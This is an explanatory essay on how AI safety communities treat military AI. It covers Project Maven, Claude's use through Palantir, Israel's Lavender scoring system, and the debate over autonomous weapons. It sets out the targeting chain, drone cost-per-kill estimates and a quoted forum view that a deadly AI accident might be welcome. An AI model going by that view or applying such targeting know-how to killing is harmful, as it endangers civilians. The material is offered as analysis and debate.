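# How AI safety communities respond to military uses of AI

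## The communities and the military uses in question

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, choose targets, plan operations and watch populations. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, disagree about whether they should concern themselves with these uses and, if so, which ones to oppose. The disagreement got a test case in 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) broke with Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. In these debates, "military misuse" can mean any use by armed forces or intelligence agencies that a speaker judges wrong, so the term is unclear unless the speaker explains why the use is wrong.

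### Who the communities are

The AI safety communities are informal groups of researchers, company staff, donors, forum writers and campaigners. Many of these people are most concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or a permanent seizure of power.

The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams that test models for dangerous abilities and train them to refuse harmful requests. These firms also sell to governments. Anthropic is the clearest example. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, it was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI executives who thought the industry took safety too lightly, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion.

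Research non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research work outside the companies. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that may not cooperate. These non-profits rely mostly on donations, and they need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. Much of the money comes from a few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other channels.

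Much of the debate happens on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. A popular post on either site is one person's opinion that many readers liked, and it doesn't commit any organisation to that view.

Campaign groups address the public and legislators. The Future of Life Institute organises open letters and lobbies on AI issues, including weapons, while PauseAI wants to halt the training of the most powerful models. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, came mostly out of human-rights and disarmament work and only partly overlaps with the AI safety communities.

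AI ethics and accountability researchers study the harm that AI already does to people and their rights. Many of them criticise the safety communities for focusing on speculative dangers, though some people belong to both camps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, one of the ethics camp's research bodies, has called military talk of AI's speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" because she finds the models so inaccurate. Outsiders often merge the two camps. *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an essay by an AI researcher in Current Affairs, treats fears of deceptive machines and complaints about biased chatbots as parts of a single "AI ethics" movement. It accuses the whole movement of ignoring war, which is a poor description of AI Now given Khlaaf's criticism of military targeting.

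Money and staff move between AI companies and the safety groups outside them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. METR began inside a research group that Paul Christiano set up after he left OpenAI. So a researcher who criticises an AI company may well be funded by a grant from one of its early investors.

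### One target, from data to attack

Suppose an air force is looking for mobile missile launchers, and a drone films one parked under trees. The US sequence starts when a commander asks for options, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which takes the sequence from Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

The launcher may first appear in a few seconds of video among thousands of hours, in a radio signal, or perhaps in a satellite image from the day before. People can't review all of this data. In 2022, an executive of the satellite firm Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). AI pattern-recognition software sifts the feeds and flags what might matter.

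In the analysis stage, a computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, draws a box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that such models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Somebody therefore has to set the threshold above which a detection counts. With a low threshold, more ordinary lorries are passed up the chain as launchers. A careful analyst also looks for a second kind of evidence, such as an intercepted call.

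To nominate the launcher for attack, intelligence staff enter it in a database that may hold thousands of possible targets. Software can rank these targets by importance. The staff keep a separate no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist whom Americans call a weaponeer then matches the target with a munition. Software can help by checking which aircraft or batteries are near enough, are fast enough and have enough fuel to strike.

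A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and the commander approves or rejects the target. Under the law of war, the target must be military, and the civilian harm the commander expects must not be excessive relative to the military gain. RUSI thinks it unlikely that anyone has programmed this judgement into a model. Software still affects the judgement because it has shaped the list the commander sees and how fast new entries arrive. If the launcher is about to drive off, there is less time for all of this, including estimating civilian deaths.

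Planners then write the target into an order for a particular unit, which carries out the attack. AI may steer the missile or drone in its last seconds. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes software that reads those assessments and produces new target lists within minutes.

Data collection and analysis are also used for surveillance away from any battlefield. An agency conducts mass domestic surveillance when it collects or analyses data on its own country's population at large, without suspicion of particular people. The legal boundary is less clear than the phrase suggests. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the US government defended its bulk collection of records of who called whom by arguing that these records deserved less protection than the contents of calls. Scientific American points out that the argument at the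 time concerned human analysts searching the records. An AI system can search all of them for patterns.

### Decision support, partial autonomy and full autonomy

Until the attack, the software in the launcher example is a decision-support system, which means it proposes targets, rankings or plans and a person approves them. Autonomy in the stricter sense is a property of the weapon.

A partially autonomous weapon automates some steps, such as navigation or tracking, while a person decides on the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and continue after losing the radio link.

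A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Such weapons are older than the current AI boom. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as fully autonomous too. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's decision, and its manufacturer disputes that it did.

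Under the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The definition includes weapons whose operator watches and can call off an attack. "Semi-autonomous" weapons may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

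The directive does not forbid full autonomy. Three senior officials must approve a proposed autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt class, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent need. Just Security infers that the US currently authorises no offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly a whole mission unaided, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which makes it semi-autonomous in use.

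These rules may soon change. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December Vincent (2026) reported on the next steps towards it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Project Maven, and how Claude reached a classified network

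Project Maven is the best-documented decision-support programme. The Pentagon founded it in 2017, at first to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied technology until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then took over. The main product today is the Maven Smart System, which shows satellite, drone, radar and intercept data on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used a version that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the units that could strike it, orders the strike and watches the result.

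Budget papers, public demonstrations and named officials leave little doubt about what Maven is for, but how well it works is harder to judge. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rates. It also quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. That comparison measures output per person, so it doesn't show how many targets were wrong.

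Maven's computer-vision models each do a narrow job, while Claude is a general-purpose large language model trained on a broad range of text and code. It came in through a contractor because a developer cannot simply run its public service on classified military networks and needs a partner whose platform the government has already approved. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude on classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which was cleared for data up to the "secret" level. By public accounts, no large language model had run inside classified systems before. Through Palantir's tools, Maven users can, for instance, ask Claude questions about a set of documents in ordinary English or set up an assistant that looks for patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic won its own $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

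Soldiers therefore use the developer's model through another company's platform. Anthropic's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models, still applies to them. The Pentagon later asked for "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the supplier. Anthropic kept two red lines, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it would not permit under any terms then on offer. The US government then designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products from their contracts.

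### Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham made Lavender public in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to a summary by Fortune (2024).

Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructed the probable method from a talk and a book by two Israeli officers. The technique, positive-unlabelled learning, starts from a set of people the army already suspects, with everyone else unlabelled. An algorithm finds traits common among the suspects and looks for them in everyone else. Being in a chat group with a suspect might raise a person's score, as might often changing phones or addresses. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a possible target. Errors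 in the starting set carry over into the results, and Fortune reports that this set included some civil defence workers.

The sources put the system's accuracy at 90%. Ynet says the figure comes from a random sample that the intelligence unit checked itself, and RUSI cites the corresponding 10% misidentification rate. If that rate held across a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no real tie to an armed group, although being listed did not by itself mean being attacked. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target at the approval stage, enough to check that the target was a man, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

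The Israeli army denies the central claims about Lavender. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The army says that it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist, that the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine every target independently. This denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence division. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

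The evidence that Israel built such a scoring tool is therefore good. The evidence for the figures of 37,000, 90% and 20 seconds is weaker, because they come from unnamed officers whose claims Fortune could not verify, and RUSI thinks nobody can settle the matter without access to the systems. In both sides' accounts, Lavender is a decision-support tool, and people approve and carry out the attacks.

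### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people were killed, according to a Guardian article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters covered the report in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. Anthropic told Fox News that it would not comment on any specific operation and that all use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies. Claude's role in the raid is unknown and could have been anything from summarising documents to planning.

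The evidence from Iran is much stronger for Maven than for Claude. According to a Washington Post account reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the US hit 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of its strikes, which began on February 28, 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on the record that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds.

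Reports of Claude's part in this rely on unnamed sources, two of them according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), which adds that the Pentagon had not clarified how it used the model. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of uses, which includes intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post went further and reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Defense One, again following Joshi, disagrees, describing Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and simplifies the operator's job, but doesn't recommend targets itself. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem, since "the system" in the Post's version is Maven with Claude inside it.

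Also on February 28, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base, and US intelligence records did not reflect its conversion years earlier. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Defense One attributes the strike to the armed forces acquiring targets faster than anyone could check them. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear but reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That could still be consistent with the officials' explanation if the software used the outdated records and nobody caught the mistake.

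## Whether military AI belongs within AI safety

People who work in AI safety define the field differently. Their definitions determine whether it covers a targeting system that works as intended, meaning that it ranks the people and buildings its operators want ranked and the attacks hit the intended targets.

### Three definitions of the field

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), distinguishes three conceptions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a machine's hazards, estimate how likely each one is and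 propose ways to reduce the total risk. Under this conception, work that doesn't use engineering methods falls outside AI safety, even if it might prevent harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss targeting systems, but Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, is a good test case. The Safety Conception covers it most easily. They list state warfare among the catastrophic harms that AI could enable, and surveillance among the social harms. Under this definition, civilian deaths count as harm even when a commander foresaw and accepted them and nothing malfunctioned. The death of a militant is harder to classify. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety research assumes the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful. The army considers killing militants the purpose of the system, and the definition doesn't settle whether those deaths are harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini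 also place questions of power and legitimacy outside harm reduction, and whether an army is entitled to fight a particular war seems to be one of those questions. So a researcher who accepts the Safety Conception can study how to reduce civilian deaths, but needs some further view about the war before calling the militants' deaths harmful.

Under the Catastrophic Conception, a working targeting system matters only if it makes a much larger disaster more likely, for example by helping to start a war between nuclear powers. Military AI can still be a subject of AI safety research under this definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 survey of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which lists autonomous warfare alongside bioterrorism. But the definition excludes research whose only aim is to protect the people Lavender might wrongly mark today.

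The Engineering Conception gives different results depending on what counts as the system. If the system is the software alone, a tool that meets its specified error rate passes. If the system includes the approving officer, the 20-second checks that one officer described become a hazard, because a check that short can't catch much. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people in San Francisco, defines safety more broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. It adds that nobody can assess safety without knowing the intended use and how much risk is acceptable in it. The second requirement is hard to meet in war, because engineers can measure whether a system stays under a limit on wrongful deaths but can't use their methods to decide what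 the limit should be. A very accurate system serving an unjust campaign would also stay under the limit.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the three definitions of AI safety by how well each explains what the field's existing research has in common and how much each would reduce harm. They point out that much technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a boundary between the two hides a useful similarity. To compare the effects on harm, they imagine three research communities, one for each definition, and conclude that a community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction will prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects in advance.

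Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about harm is close to true by definition, since they describe the first community as one that already ranks its projects well. Real researchers know some problems better than others, and a field that takes on every harm may handle each of them worse. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry that a broad definition would take attention away from work on catastrophe. They reply that such work would keep its priority if it really did prevent the most harm. Similarly, someone could agree that a military system such as Lavender is an AI safety problem and still think safety researchers should work on something else.

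### What official safety reports leave out

Official AI safety reports have mostly left out military use. The clearest exclusion is in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can do a wide range of tasks. It mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a use of narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few similar ones, and as a very small part of what militaries do with AI. It excludes such topics because they are "covered in other fora".

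The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) does not exclude military uses from its stated scope, which is "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI at the frontier of its capabilities. Its risk chapters cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The report discusses state-associated hackers under cyberattacks, but devotes no chapter to how governments use AI in their own armed forces. This may be partly because it sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and the side effects of wide adoption. An army using a working model in ways it says are lawful doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the previous year's, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well. It is meant to complement other assessments,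 such as that of a United Nations scientific panel.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed at a meeting that May, also favours general-purpose systems. It covers only technical research, which excludes policy, and it leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Applied to armed forces, this scope oddly excludes Maven's computer-vision models and a scoring tool like Lavender but includes Claude, which runs inside Maven. A researcher who followed it could study how Claude summarises intelligence about a building, but not the model that first identified the building in a drone video.

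The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) excludes military AI most openly. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the report. It calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but declines to examine them, "in keeping with" its research focus, without explaining why that focus leaves them out. Dozens of companies, universities and international bodies contributed, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and a regional office of UNESCO. Such a mixed group may find it easier to agree on AI in hospitals than on AI in armies, though the report doesn't give this as a reason.

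A safety institute's mission can be worded broadly enough to include military AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 vision statement, which promised to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Taken alone, that phrase would cover a model on a classified network as well as one in a school.

### The case for leaving military use out

The claim that military AI is "covered in other fora" is one premise of a longer argument for leaving it out of AI safety, which people usually make in pieces. The full argument is that effort should go to the largest risks, that military AI does less harm today than advanced AI may do later, that other groups already work on military AI, and that safety researchers have little skill or influence in that area.

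Many people in AI safety communities accept that the largest risks should come first. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on the dangers of technology such as biometric surveillance. He replied that all other issues cease to matter once humanity is extinct. Yet his institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, so people can put the largest risks first and still work on military AI. Some people with similar concerns criticized the campaign. In 2017 more than 100 experts, including Elon Musk, asked the United Nations to ban such weapons, and Kyle Bogosian responded on the EA Forum that effective altruists shouldn't spend effort stopping them. He gave the institute's work as an example of what to avoid.

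In 2024 a LessWrong user asked how the ever increasing use of AI in the military affected readers' "p(doom)", the forum's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The user mentioned Lavender, Anduril, Palantir and OpenAI's deletion of a clause against military use, and found it strange to have heard so little recent discussion. The shortest answer was "It doesn't." Another person wrote that an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would have many ways to do it without armed robots. Someone else pointed out that today's military robots can't repair themselves, copy themselves or make long-term plans.

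Some respondents thought military AI did matter to AI safety. One said that large robot armies would moderately raise the probability of doom because they would make a violent takeover by AI easier. The same person thought that narrow targeting software had little direct effect but might set bad precedents. Another person saw evidence of strong pressure to let military AI systems operate on their own, and so found promises of human accountability hard to believe. Someone else argued that military AI lowers the risk. This person thought that strict global regulation was humanity's best chance and that politicians would agree to it only after seeing AI do obvious damage, so an accident in which military AI killed thousands of people "could be really great for p(doom)". The respondent called this a sad thing to think and hoped that harmless demonstrations would be enough.

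The respondents were a handful of volunteers, and they answered in terms of extinction because they had been asked about extinction. Still, their answers show how the Catastrophic Conception limits a discussion of Lavender. Respondents could say that war was disturbing, or that military robots might be bad for other reasons, but the question did not prompt them to go further.

No military use of AI so far has caused harm near the scale of human extinction. But people who compare risks normally multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The probability of extinction is in dispute, while people have already died in attacks planned with AI. The World Internet Conference writers, who left out military uses, reach a similar view of civilian ones. They say that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done damage, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe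 remain poorly understood.

Present harm may also grow. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to give, says that drones in Ukraine can evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. It compares this with an estimate by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that AI could push the cost of each death in armed conflict below $400. The $1,000 figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of cheap drones, so it is weak evidence about AI. The charity also says that AI let the Israeli military identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before.

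It is also possible that AI prevents some deaths. One LessWrong respondent suggested that targeting software may reduce indiscriminate killing. A participant in the discussion of *On AI Weapons*, an EA Forum analysis, similarly argued that automating frontline combat could increase precision and help prevent atrocities. If they are right, counting everyone killed in attacks that used AI overstates the harm AI adds. The officers' account of Lavender suggests the opposite, since they described software that gave the army far more people to attack. Outsiders can't decide between these views without test results from real systems, and the AI Now Institute says that only the suppliers have those.

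Whether other groups have the subject covered depends on the military use. Autonomous weapons have had plenty of diplomatic attention. The EA Forum post *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who told a meeting that human control over the use of force was essential. But the post also reports, citing a September 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, that none of the countries leading the development of these weapons had adopted substantive, binding rules. The interim report gave autonomous weapons as its example of a topic for other forums, which leaves out decision-support systems such as Lavender. AI Now adds that the UN's efforts lack specifics because nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable, and that courts and legislatures mostly lack the expertise to challenge suppliers' claims. So diplomats, lawyers and campaigners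 may well be dealing with the law and politics while nobody independent is testing the software.

Safety researchers might be able to help with some of the problems in military AI. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), many AI-enabled weapons already rely on models and tools from civilian research. Its examples include a targeting model that learned from images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and a commander who defers to a planning tool's faulty advice. Researchers who study how models behave on unfamiliar data, or how people come to trust a machine too much, would recognise both problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also starts from the view that military systems will probably have the same weaknesses as other AI. It takes nuclear arms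 control as its model, partly because people in AI already share some intuitions about deterrence. These shared weaknesses are a good reason for diplomats to take technical advice, but a poorer reason for AI researchers to lead the negotiations, which require knowledge of law, verification and military practice that few of them have.

Some critics doubt that safety researchers have the right technical skill either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people in AI safety borrowed terms from safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper says AI developers now attach this term, along with "red-teaming", to claims nobody can verify. If so, the methods AI safety has developed for chatbots may not help determine whether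 a targeting system is fit for use. That supports the premise about skill, although the paper concludes that the safety discussion should prioritize military systems and that the field should return to the older engineering methods.

Safety researchers' influence over military AI depends on who employs them. François and colleagues count Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Scale AI among the companies willing to supply US national security work, so some safety staff work for firms whose models armed forces want. Anthropic used this position to insist on two limits, and the government responded by designating it a supply chain risk, so the influence is real, but using it can harm the company. A researcher at a non-profit faces both the supplier's secrecy and the military's, and may never see the system. Working inside the military also brings restrictions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*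 warns that university laboratories that come under classification rules can no longer publish or collaborate freely.

Together, the premises give a specialist in deceptive models, for example, a decent reason not to switch to studying Lavender. They give the whole field a much weaker reason to exclude military AI, because some AI safety researchers have relevant skills and it isn't clear that anyone else is testing decision-support systems.

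### Is the safety conversation silent?

In *Safety and War*, a post written after Lavender became public, the AI Now Institute accuses people who discuss AI safety of staying silent on "arguably the most high-stake risks". Its examples are Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems for selecting targets. It says both have facilitated massacres of civilians without accountability or oversight. This description conflicts with the Israeli army's account of Lavender.

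The AI Now Institute argues from safety engineering that a system's fitness for use can be judged only against a stated purpose and an agreed threshold of risk. Armed forces and suppliers haven't published evidence that would allow this judgment. Instead, they justify deploying risky systems now by pointing to abilities that AI may acquire in a few years. AI Now also worries that because armed forces and ordinary customers use the same general-purpose models, export controls are harder to apply and attackers have more ways in, such as tampering with training data. It sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing shows that they are safe enough.

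A lack of published evidence is enough to support the case for a moratorium, however the disputed facts about Gaza are resolved. An army could object that it never held human analysts with paper maps to this standard, and that the fair test is whether AI does better than they did, though AI Now would presumably ask for evidence that it does.

François and colleagues, who include people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, repeat the charge of neglect. Their support isn't independent, because Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now is also an author and the passage on military use cites her work. Their paper also shows how easily the neglect continues. They urge a wider discussion that would include warfare, but the risks they chose to work on are child safety, harmful content, discrimination, privacy and simple attacks on models.

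AI safety communities have not literally been "silent" about military AI. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on autonomous weapons, Founders Pledge has researched automated war, and EA Forum members have argued about both for years. Some of those members defended the weapons, so discussion doesn't always mean opposition. It is more plausible that these communities have neglected the subject, especially decision-support systems, which come up much less in these examples than autonomous weapons do. The LessWrong user's impression that there was little discussion of the subject in 2024 supports this, but one person's impression can't establish how much discussion there was.

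The largest available count, by Silva and Oduro, covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. A second pass checked the likely safety and ethics papers and coded them in detail, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. To test the labels, the researchers ran samples through a different model, which matched 85% of the second-pass decisions to keep or drop a paper. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements by hand.

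The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it narrowly passed the number of ethics papers. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, the study's subject, and none named Black communities.

The study had no category for military systems, so it did not measure attention to military use. The nearest category is "surveillance & policing", which contains 27 papers and belongs to ethics. The definition of safety would also have skewed any such count, because Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow one from company safety frameworks, which centres on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about wrongful deaths from an existing targeting system might well have been classified under ethics. Conference abstracts also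 leave out forum posts, grants and policy work, where much of the debate about weapons has taken place.

Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of uncooperative models, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Some of the other work may indirectly reduce catastrophic risks, but the small number of papers focused on them makes it harder to argue that researchers neglect military AI because catastrophic risks already take up their time.

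Safety researchers also seldom study AI in use anywhere. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited one. Researchers who rarely study AI in hospitals or banks are unlikely to study it in a targeting cell, where access is much harder. Some may keep quiet to avoid taking sides in the Gaza war, but their habit of studying models in the laboratory would leave out Lavender even without that concern.

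## Autonomous weapons and concentrated power as catastrophic risks

Some people who worry mainly about catastrophic risk oppose certain military uses of AI because they think these could set off a much larger disaster. They worry mostly about fully autonomous weapons. Cheap ones might kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, and automated forces might start a war that nobody intended. Rival states might rush to deploy barely tested systems. A leader with an automated army might no longer need anyone's consent to rule.

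### The campaign of 2015 to 2018

The campaign against these weapons started before most of this reasoning was written down. In July 2015 two AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) writes in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Future of Life Institute helped organise it, and GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea to Russell. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". EDGE3 (2015), a company that signed, reprinted the letter's definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people choose all the targets.

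The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Stop Killer Robots republished a remark by Max Tegmark that the people building the technology didn't want "anything to do with this".

In November 2017 Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which a company boss presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and student activists, and nobody can say who sent them. In July 2018 the institute followed the film with a pledge by companies and researchers, including Google DeepMind, not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike the 2015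 letter, which asked governments to act, the pledge committed the signatories themselves, though nobody could enforce it. It also left them free to work on decision-support systems such as Project Maven.

The campaign had critics from the beginning. Within days of the letter, the philosopher Jai Galliott called it "misguided" and "reckless" and recommended welcoming the weapons, as Walsh recounts in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. Kyle Bogosian objected in more detail in *On AI Weapons*, an EA Forum essay from November 2019. He argued that the campaign mostly influenced engineers and voters in Western democracies, and that it would weaken the countries that protect Taiwan and eastern Europe while leaving Russia and China largely untouched. He advised anyone who still opposed the weapons to work directly for a treaty rather than stir up general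 hostility to them.

### Cheap weapons that kill at scale

By 2020 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had the impression that many effective altruists doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. He answered them on the EA Forum and LessWrong in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He set aside cyberweapons and software that helps people identify targets, so his case doesn't cover Lavender. He worried most about small weapons that hunt people, and much less about systems that attack crewed vehicles or shoot down missiles.

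The first route to catastrophe is mass killing by a small number of people. An army using guns or aircraft needs people to fire, fly and supply them, so the number of deaths rises roughly with the number of people who help. Autonomous weapons would remove this limit, because one person could give a description of the targets to any number of machines. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that can kill many people without needing many people to help. Autonomous weapons would also be easier to transport and hide than a nuclear bomb, would leave buildings standing, and could pick out victims by ethnicity, language or face. Aguirre thought these features made their use more likely.

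He estimated that mass production could bring the price of a small armed drone down to $100. If half of them failed, each death would take two drones, or $200, and he doubled that to allow for delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and he thought the drones might fit in one shipping container.

Bogosian replied that drones this cheap fly only about 100 metres, and that consumer drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds of dollars or more. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The first explosions would raise the alarm, and most people would already be indoors or in vehicles. He also thought that building hundreds of thousands of killing machines was too big an industrial project for a terrorist group. Aguirre agreed that small states were the more likely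 source, but pointed out that states sell weapons and lose control of them. He said that Bogosian had assumed little progress in attack and extensive preparation in defence.

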